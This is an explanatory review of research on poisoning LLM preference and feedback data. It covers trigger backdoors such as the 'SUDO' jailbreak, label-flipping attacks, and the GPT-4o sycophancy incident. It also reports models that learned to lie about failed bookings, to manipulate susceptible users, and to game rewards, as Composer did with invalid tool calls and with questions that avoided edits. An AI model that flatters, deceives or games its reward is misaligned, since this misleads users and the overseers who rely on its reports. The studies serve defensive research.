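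Real feedback is messier. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines how people react to chatbots' answers in their messages. In LMSYS, a public collection of chatbot conversations, prompts linked to positive feedback averaged 0.18 on a set of quality measures that included specificity and complexity, compared with 0.31 for randomly chosen prompts. The paper also reproduces a conversation in which a user praised the model for answers obtained through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. The user may only have wanted more such answers, but a developer who trained on that praise would still have rewarded the harmful ones. Real logs therefore contain the kind of feedback the attack relies on, even if nobody put it there for that purpose.

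*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of risks to systems built on language models, lists "Feedback Poisoning" among the ways to tamper with a model. It describes an adversary who manipulates the rating option that a provider uses for retraining. The listing means that experts consider the attack possible, but does not show that anyone has carried it out.

Hilel and colleagues wrote in the first version that they had contacted major providers to help them reduce the risk. None of the providers appears to have replied publicly. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments either, so the central numbers depend on one team's work with small models. A replication would need little computing, since the runs for the first version took about 265 hours in total on a single chip.

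*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* describes related experiments that trained models by reinforcement learning on votes from simulated users, none of whom were trying to poison the models. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users to earn their approval. This supports the general point that votes can teach a model far more than tone and style, but the experiments did not test the coin-flip attack.

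### False feedback that failed to take hold

A more recent experiment helps to explain why false feedback can enter training and still change little. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies SkillOpt, a system that improves a text file of instructions, called a Skill, without changing the model's weights. The model receives this file with every task. SkillOpt runs the model on training tasks and compares the results with reference answers, then another model call proposes edits to the file in response to the failures. SkillOpt keeps an edited file only if it scores higher on a separate set of validation tasks. The attacker contributes tasks with false reference answers and has no access to the file.

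In a test with short factual questions, Koh and colleagues poisoned 30% of 400 training questions. They put a trigger, a short code in brackets, in front of each poisoned question and replaced the correct answer with a fixed phrase. In all three runs, the final file contained a rule linking the code to the phrase. The model then answered with the phrase on all 200 test questions that contained the code and on none of the 200 that did not. In the run that allowed a direct comparison, the model answered 169 of 200 clean questions correctly with the poisoned file and 171 with an honestly produced file.

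The same attack failed in all three runs with spreadsheet tasks, where the planted behaviour was to write a phrase in a particular cell while completing the real task. The false feedback reached the system, since each of the 144 groups of poisoned results that Koh and colleagues examined contained the trigger, the phrase and the cell. But the model that proposed the edits turned these details into general advice and dropped the exact wording, so there was no precise rule to keep in the file. The two tests differed in several ways, and Koh and colleagues do not claim that the greater complexity of the spreadsheet tasks caused the failure.

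Validation also made a difference. In a smaller experiment with ten poisoned references among 100 training questions, the rule appeared in proposed files but never in the chosen one while the validation answers were clean. When the attacker also controlled 5 of the 100 validation answers, the rule reached the chosen file. Each condition had only one run, which is enough to show that the effect can happen but provides little evidence of how often. This matters to any developer who uses votes to train a candidate and then to judge it in an A/B test, because a hostile user can influence both steps.

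Koh and colleagues conclude that exposure to false feedback does not ensure that the planted behaviour persists. The open-ended results of Hilel and colleagues fit this conclusion, since training on the false votes changed which statement the model preferred but seldom changed what it wrote. When Koh and colleagues deleted the rule from one of the finished files, the behaviour stopped, but a model trained on false votes has no such line to delete because the effect is spread across its weights.

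## Annotators who poison preference data

The attacker in the coin-flip experiments had to get the model to produce the false sentence before voting for it. A paid annotator often has a simpler task, because if one of the two answers shown is already harmful, they only have to mark it as better. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, worked out how such an annotator could plant a backdoor, and much of the later research on poisoned preference pairs starts from their attack. All the results in this section come from laboratory experiments in which researchers poisoned the data themselves and trained their own copies of models on it.

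### A trigger that unlocks harmful answers

Developers who want a model to refuse dangerous requests ask annotators to write such requests and to mark the less harmful of two answers. In Rando and Tramèr's attack, a malicious annotator ends the request with a secret word, "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly whenever the word appears, and RLHF then trains the language model to give them. Anyone who knows the word can add it to any request and get a harmful answer.

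Rando and Tramèr simulated this with about 42,500 pairs that Anthropic published for training harmless models. They added the word to a random share of the prompts, swapped the labels on those pairs, and trained reward models built from Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The table shows how often a reward model with seven billion weights scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of pairs poisoned | Number of pairs | Correct without the trigger | Correct with the trigger |
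|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A result below 50% means the reward model usually gives the harmful answer the higher score, so 212 pairs were enough to corrupt it. The scores without the trigger did not fall, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the attack.

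The language model was much harder to corrupt. It began to give harmful answers after the trigger only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the pairs, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. This is mainly because the attacker loses control of the answers in the last phase of RLHF. The reward model learns from harmful answers that are already in the data, but the language model has to generate its own. If it rarely generates a harmful answer after the trigger, it rarely receives the false reward. Poisoning more pairs helps the attacker because it makes the reward model favour harmful answers more strongly and puts the trigger into more of the prompts on which the language model is trained. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false labels because it has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

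The 5% threshold depends on the set-up. The attack also worked at 3%, though less strongly, when training made two passes through the prompts instead of one. An attack limited to requests about murder worked at 3% too, but had little effect on other subjects. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer uses the same prompts to train both models and does not check the labels. Even so, they thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. Searching the data for harmful requests would not expose the attack, because safety data is supposed to contain them.

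RLHF also made the backdoor broader. When Rando and Tramèr trained a model only on the poisoned example answers, without the reward model, the trigger did not work on new subjects. RLHF made the attack harder to carry out, but when it succeeded, the trigger worked on almost anything.

### Changing only the labels

In many projects, annotators do not write the prompts and cannot insert a strange word. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who can only swap labels and wants the model to give longer answers, which cost more where customers pay by the token. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, so that swapping their labels does little other damage. It then swaps the labels on the pairs with the largest difference in length.

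With 5% of the labels swapped by RankPoison, a Llama model gave a longer answer than its clean counterpart to 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The figure was 57% when the swapped labels were chosen at random from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with RankPoison and to 13.7% with random swaps, so careful selection made the attack stronger and less noticeable. Wang and colleagues also used the word "How" at the start of a question as a trigger, and the poisoned model gave longer answers to 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of those without it.

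Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, repeated the harmful-answer attack on DPO, using the same Anthropic data and three open models with about seven billion weights each. They report that the attack on DPO works with only 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, compared with at least 4% for reinforcement learning. Most of the difference comes from how they chose the pairs. They first trained a clean model on the whole data set, then poisoned the pairs whose answers this model separated most clearly.

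GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's triggered answers at 3.42 out of 5 after five passes through data in which 0.5% of pairs had been selected and poisoned. With 0.5% of pairs chosen at random, the rating was 2.26, and it took 4% of pairs chosen at random to reach 3.43. An attacker who cannot select pairs therefore needs to poison about the same share for DPO as for RLHF. Selecting pairs requires access to the full data set and the model, which an ordinary annotator would not have. Using a different model to select them may not help much either, because the best pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with the best pairs for the other two models.

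Choosing which preference pairs to poison still seems to matter more for DPO than for RLHF, where Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the pairs with the largest difference in harm had little advantage over choosing pairs at random.

### Writing the answers

People who contribute to a public data set can write whole examples. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this access to promote or criticise, without any trigger, a named target such as Coca-Cola, Pfizer or refugees. They had a language model rewrite good answers to mention the target favourably or unfavourably, then added the rewritten answers to the data as preferred. They also added pairs that marked the opposite opinion as worse.

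In one test they added 2,000 such pairs to about 44,000 honest ones. A clean reward model scored the planted answers above the human-preferred ones in 22% of comparisons, and the poisoned model did so in 88%. Its accuracy on honest pairs stayed at 72%. In a second data set, adding poisoned pairs equal to 1% of the original data was enough for a similar result.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the language model by "best-of-N". The model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selects the best, and the language model trains on the selected answers. In most of their experiments, one round doubled the number of answers that mentioned the target in the desired way. This form of RLHF suits an attacker who wants to promote an answer the model rarely gives. If a model mentions Coca-Cola in only 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 32 answers mentions it is 1 − 0.98³²,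 or about 48%. A corrupted reward model can then select that answer for training. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack, which fits Rando and Tramèr's view that reusing the prompts is important.

### Comparing 22 models

These experiments used different data, goals and models, so their percentages are hard to compare. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran two standard attacks on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained the models with DPO and triggered both attacks with the sentence "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

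In the first attack, content injection, the attacker tries to make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The attacker uses GPT-4o-mini to work the chosen term into the preferred answer in 3% of the pairs. Fu and colleagues measured how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the term after the trigger than a clean model did.

The second attack, alignment deterioration, lowers one quality of the answers: helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or the ability to follow instructions. It uses UltraFeedback, which has a separate score for each quality. In 5% of the pairs, the attacker marks the answer with the lower score for the chosen quality as better. The attacker favours pairs of similar overall quality, where a swap looks less suspicious. A separate reward model then measures how far the chosen quality drops when the trigger is present.

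The effect of content injection varied widely between models. Averaged over the four names, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Alignment deterioration affected every model, lowering helpfulness by 21 to 58 points and honesty by only 0.2 to 12. Without the trigger, most poisoned models behaved almost exactly like clean ones.

Larger models were not reliably safer. The table gives the average results for the Qwen 2.5 family.

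| Weights | Rise in mentions of the name (percentage points) | Drop in the targeted quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 29.2 | 23.3 |
| 3 billion | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| 14 billion | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| 32 billion | 54.0 | 33.5 |

The drop in quality grows at every step, though this may be partly because a better model has more quality to lose. Content injection shows no such regular pattern. In Llama 2, it rose by 67 points for the model with 7 billion weights but only 12 points for the one with 13 billion.

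A low score in this benchmark is weak evidence that a model is resistant, because results depend heavily on the trigger. Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by only 5.6 points when the trigger was "What do you think?" but by 96.6 points when it was "SUDO". Fu and colleagues found that triggers which don't fit the surrounding text tend to work better. This may be because a model learns to link a new behaviour to a word that appears nowhere else more easily than to a common question.

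Fu and colleagues also compared five training methods, using Llama-2-7B and the second attack. Quality dropped by an average of 30.0 points with DPO, between 27.6 and 28.6 with three alternatives, and 22.7 with IPO (identity preference optimization). DPO can keep widening the gap between two answers indefinitely, while IPO aims for a fixed gap, and Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO's resistance comes partly from fitting the data less closely. However, IPO also produced the largest change in behaviour without the trigger, so the attack's effects were less confined to prompts containing it.

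Another of the methods, rDPO, is meant to tolerate wrong labels, but its result of 28.6 is hardly better than ordinary DPO's. This is not very surprising, because such methods usually assume that errors are random, while an attacker's errors all push in one direction. The comparison covered only one model and did not include RLHF with a separate reward model.

In a final experiment, Fu and colleagues put "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" into the poisoned prompts, and 2022 or 2023 into the clean ones. The helpfulness of Llama-3-8B fell from about 63 to 27 for the poisoned years. It also fell to 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data, while 2020 and 2021 had no effect. Searching the training data would therefore not have revealed every trigger, and removing the exact triggers from users' prompts would not have disabled the backdoor.

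### Does the share or the number matter?

Most of this research reports the share of data that the attacker poisoned. If an attack's success depends on that share, large developers gain protection simply by collecting more honest data. Rando and Tramèr's 5% would be 50,000 pairs in a set of one million. But the about 2,130 pairs that made up 5% of their data might also be enough in a set of one million if success depends on the number of poisoned pairs.

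Fu and colleagues varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, their fit is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned fraction of the data. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can have a substantial effect, but their own formula makes this doubtful. A share of 0.1% raises the predicted frequency only from 0.061% of answers to 0.070%. The relationship can't hold for large shares either, since the corresponding formula for Trump passes 100% at a share of about 2.7%. In any case, the size of the data set stayed the same, so the share and the number of poisoned pairs rose together, and the experiment cannot tell which of them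 caused the effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, using proportionally more text for larger models, and planted documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

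Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. Using OpenAI's public service, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest set but less than 0.1% of the largest. In a similar test, Llama-3.1-8B learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Under the formula they fitted to those results, a data set 100 times as large needs only three or four more poisoned examples, although they warn that other formulas might fit as well.

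In the German test, the number fell from 90 to 20 when Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold. They did not test preference pairs or show that their backdoors would survive the training a developer would normally do afterwards.

#### Why the two findings may both be right

Suppose that many annotators judge the same pair of answers, and a reward model fits their labels as closely as possible. The model will give each answer a chance of winning equal to its share of the labels. To bring that chance to 50%, an attacker needs 100 false labels against 100 honest ones, or 10,000 against 10,000. Only the share of false labels matters in this case, not their number, because honest labels offset false ones. Honest traffic had the same effect in Kloft and Laskov's anomaly detector.

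An attacker can also add a rare trigger to every false pair. Because no honest pair contains the trigger, the model can learn the false preference for prompts that include it while still learning the honest preference for ordinary prompts. Adding more honest pairs hardly weakens the false preference. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples for the model to connect the trigger with the false preference, and that number depends little on the size of the data set.

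Several results fit this explanation. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison 25% of the pairs, even when they selected which ones, to match the effect of poisoning 50% at random, because the remaining honest pairs trained the model to do the opposite. Baumgärtner and colleagues also used no trigger and succeeded with far less poisoned data, but few honest pairs would have trained a model not to praise Coca-Cola. The same may be true of the false financial news in the voting experiments, where cutting the attacker's share from 10% to 1% weakened the attack only slightly. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested it directly.

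The training stage probably matters too. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the attacker's text, while a poisoned preference pair affects its output less directly. The attacks also differ in difficulty. A model can produce gibberish or switch to German in the same way for every prompt, but how to fit a brand name naturally into an answer depends on the question. Both differences could mean that poisoning preferences takes more examples, without making the required number grow with the size of the data set.

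Rando and Tramèr offer some evidence that the share of poisoned data matters in RLHF. In two passes at 3%, the language model trained on about 2,550 poisoned prompts, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. They took this as a sign that the share matters more than the number. But the two passes repeated the same 1,276 prompts, which probably have less effect than 2,130 different ones. The second pass also made a failed attack succeed while the share stayed at 3%, so the experiment could support either explanation, share or number. A better test would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed and add more and more honest ones, for both DPO and RLHF.

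### Fewer labels for the same effect

A larger data set can even help an attacker who sees all of it. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, an AAAI conference paper, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) look for the fewest label changes that will produce a given reward model. Their basic analysis assumes that a reward model describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, called features, and that training adjusts only the weight of each feature in the score.

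Let φᵢ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair i, and ζᵢ the change that the attacker makes to the label of that pair. The changes influence the finished reward model only through the sum of ζᵢφᵢ over all pairs. If there are more pairs than features, many different sets of changes give the same sum. The attacker can start with any existing attack and solve

minimise Σ |ζᵢ|, keeping Σ ζᵢφᵢ the same as in the original attack

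Standard linear programming software can find the answer. Labels can't change by fractions, so the attacker has to round the result, which makes the attack slightly less exact.

Kusaka and colleagues applied this method to RankPoison with 5% of labels swapped, and trained three models with DPO. The method cut the number of swaps by 20% to 30% in a data set of 160,800 pairs, and by 8% to 13% in one of 73,907. It did not reduce the number in a set of 3,820, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features. Some of the reductions weakened the attack. In the largest set, the poisoned version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave answers 55% longer than normal before the swaps were reduced and 27% longer afterwards.

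Even with the largest reduction, the attacker must swap about 5,600 labels, or 3.5% of the data. The attacker also needs access to every pair, its original label and the reward model's features. An insider might have all of these, but an annotator who sees one pair at a time would not. The analysis also implies that a reward model with more features is harder to steer, as long as training does not change those features. DPO does change them, and in experiments by Fu and colleagues, larger models trained with DPO were often easier to poison.

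## Sincere feedback that misled training: GPT-4o and Composer

In all of those experiments, researchers falsified the labels. In April 2025, sincere votes from ordinary users contributed to ChatGPT becoming sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The problem arose after an update to GPT-4o, the chatbot's main model at the time. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

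In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that such answers could affect users' mental health or encourage risky behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

The update combined several changes, including more use of user feedback, fresher data and a revised memory feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

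One of the changes added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It still considers votes useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In some cases memory also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

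OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how much weight the votes had. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that the company trained a reward model to predict votes and that the language model could too easily raise its score from that reward model. He understands why a frustrated user clicks thumbs-down, but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan would like to hear that it is good, a preference that a paid annotator has no reason to share.

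### How votes can outweigh the main signal

An invented example shows how a fairly small weight on votes can change which answer training favours. A user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Let w be the weight on votes and 1 − w the weight on the main signal. The total rewards are

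frank answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two answers score equally when w, the weight on votes, is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Above that weight, the flattering answer scores higher. The threshold is well below half because the flattering answer leads by 0.5 on votes, while the frank answer leads by only 0.2 on the main signal.

The model's behaviour starts to change well before the weight reaches 0.29. The last column below puts the total reward into the e^(r/β) formula for the best RLHF solution. It assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model can give only these two answers, which are equally likely at the start.

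| Weight on votes | Reward, frank | Reward, flattering | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 69% |

At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still earns the higher reward, but the model flatters almost three times as often as it would without votes.

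The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause a fault together. Suppose that fresher training data reduces the frank answer's lead on the main signal from 0.2 to 0.1. Without votes, the frank answer still wins by 0.1. With the old data and a weight of 0.2 on votes, it wins by 0.06. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.02.

### A live test at Meta

OpenAI's account doesn't compare versions trained with and without the vote signal, so its explanation is plausible but untested. Meta ran such a comparison on its chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights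 on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from real users. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. The larger gain is more certain, with an interval of 19% to 37%. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' judgements, so they only estimate how useful the answers were.

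The word "bye" became more common because people often add a heart when they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Users gave these hearts sincerely, but training on them made the model say goodbye because doing so raised its reward. With a weight of 0.3, it sometimes said goodbye in message after message to a user who was typing gibberish. Engineers call this reward hacking, which means the model gets a higher reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

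Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta used different prompts for each reward, so its weights don't work exactly like those in the invented example. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that putting more weight on users' approval can make a live product both more popular and less helpful.

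### Why OpenAI released the update

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test was nearly circular, because it counted the kind of votes that OpenAI had just begun to reward. The Meta experiment shows how little such a test can add. Across ten versions of Meta's model, the average score from the Love reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. A developer who trains a model on such a score should therefore expect it to do well when users vote.

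OpenAI had no release test that measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

Some expert testers said that the new model "felt" slightly off. Their reports did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against good results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

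A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, suggests that staff gave a firmer warning. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns, but the company overruled it after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. This is compatible with OpenAI's account and suggests that frequent return visits counted in the model's favour.

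Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting test results over its testers' judgement. Lambert is more sympathetic. He points out that new models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe, and that engineers are reluctant to delay a release because of a feeling when so many measurements look good. He also rejects the theory, popular among people he respects, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of complaints. OpenAI's published account supports his view, since a missing test and a new reward signal are enough to explain what happened.

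### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Staff spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback. By Sunday the 27th they saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

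The previous version may also have had the problem, and a rollback removes only the faults that the latest version introduced. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March, a month before the update, from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

OpenAI then announced several changes to its release process:

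- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Staff test each candidate for sycophancy before release.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and volunteers may try some candidates before everyone else.
- The company announces even small updates and describes their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

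A test for sycophancy would probably have caught the April fault, but it won't catch a different one, such as GPT-5's later overuse of words for goblins and other creatures. Blocking releases on the basis of testers' opinions can guard against more kinds of fault, but it depends on managers being willing to do so when the numbers look good, which they failed to do in April.

OpenAI also promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is hard because the easiest long-term measure is whether people come back. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active that week. This is only a correlation, but if people return to a chatbot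 because it pleases them, rewarding return visits could bring back the sycophancy that OpenAI wants to remove.

### When only a few users reward bad answers

GPT-4o became sycophantic with so many people that OpenAI noticed within days. A fault that affects only a few users would be harder to find. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, tests whether training on users' votes could produce such a fault.

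They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and had other language models play the users. In each round the model held thousands of conversations. The simulated users rated them, the best-rated and worst-rated became thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples, and KTO trained the model on these votes. The updated model then held the next round of conversations. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four of the situations tested:

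- In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or use violence.
- When a flight booking failed, it claimed that the booking had succeeded. The users could not see the error, so they rewarded the lie.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the disadvantages.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with whatever the user believed.

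At first, every simulated user was willing to reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded only sound advice. Even when just 2% were willing to reward harmful answers, the model learned to recognise them from the character description at the start of the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

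This works like a backdoor, though nobody planted it. The user's description is the trigger, so the honest votes of other users did little to correct it.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the change. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse on them than before. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. A developer who relied on the scores would have thought the problem was getting smaller.

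Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped but did not solve the problem. In the booking experiment, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to detect as harmful. In the therapy and political experiments, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the trained model still learned the harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones.

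The study's main weakness is that no real person took part. Language models supplied the votes, and some of the simulated preferences were unrealistic, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The 2% was also a share of therapy conversations, not of all chatbot conversations. However, the effect appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion weights, and it did not depend on telling the model outright that a user was gullible. The experiments show that votes can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often they do so in commercial products.

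### Retraining Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, described a much faster way of using feedback. Their model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Cursor infers users' opinions from what they do next, so they rarely need to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Each cycle begins with billions of tokens from people's work with the current version. Cursor's software converts their reactions into rewards, and training adjusts all of the model's weights. Staff then check the new version for significant regressions with a set of offline evaluations, and release it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when the feedback concerns the version that training will change. With older feedback, training is more likely to push a behaviour past the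 point where it helps.

Cursor had already used this approach for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simple case: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for making a suggestion is

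0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. Training with a more complicated version of this reward produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 25. Programmers got about as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions.

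Jackson and colleagues report that in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. They give no margins of error.

As with Tab, a model can also increase its share of surviving edits in an undesirable way, by attempting fewer of the edits that are likely to fail. The drop in dissatisfied messages suggests this is not the whole explanation. But neither measure shows that the code is correct. Code that runs but is insecure, like the programs in the coin-flip experiments, could easily stay in a user's project and count as a success.

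### How Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two faults, both caused by gaps in how they calculated the reward. The first concerned tool calls, the instructions by which Composer reads a file or runs a command. Cursor's software originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. On hard tasks, a genuine attempt often failed and received a negative reward, while an invalid call received no reward at all. Training therefore discouraged genuine attempts but not invalid calls, and Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor corrected this by treating invalid calls as failures.

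The second fault was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it began to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became worse than editing, and the share of conversations with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor had deliberately given Tab a reward of zero for doing nothing, to prevent bad suggestions, but the same reward allowed Composer to avoid the user's task.

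Jackson and colleagues discovered the second fault through monitoring and changed the reward function. They argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation but is also easier to expose, because real users trying to get work done will complain. This is reasonable when a model stops editing code, but less convincing for faults that users cannot see or that they like, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which real users voted for.

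Cursor's pre-release tests are more realistic than most public ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. A typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests. Separate tests cover the model's behaviour, such as how it handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. The last checks for too much editing, the opposite of the fault Jackson and colleagues found.

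During the training of Composer 2, staff also noticed that the model was writing long passages of reasoning into code comments, or using no tool except the command line. They added rewards to discourage such habits. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, again gamed its reward, on artificial coding tasks scored by automatic tests, which shows that reward hacking can happen without users in the process. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company used AI monitoring tools to find these problems.

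### Two days or five hours to notice a fault

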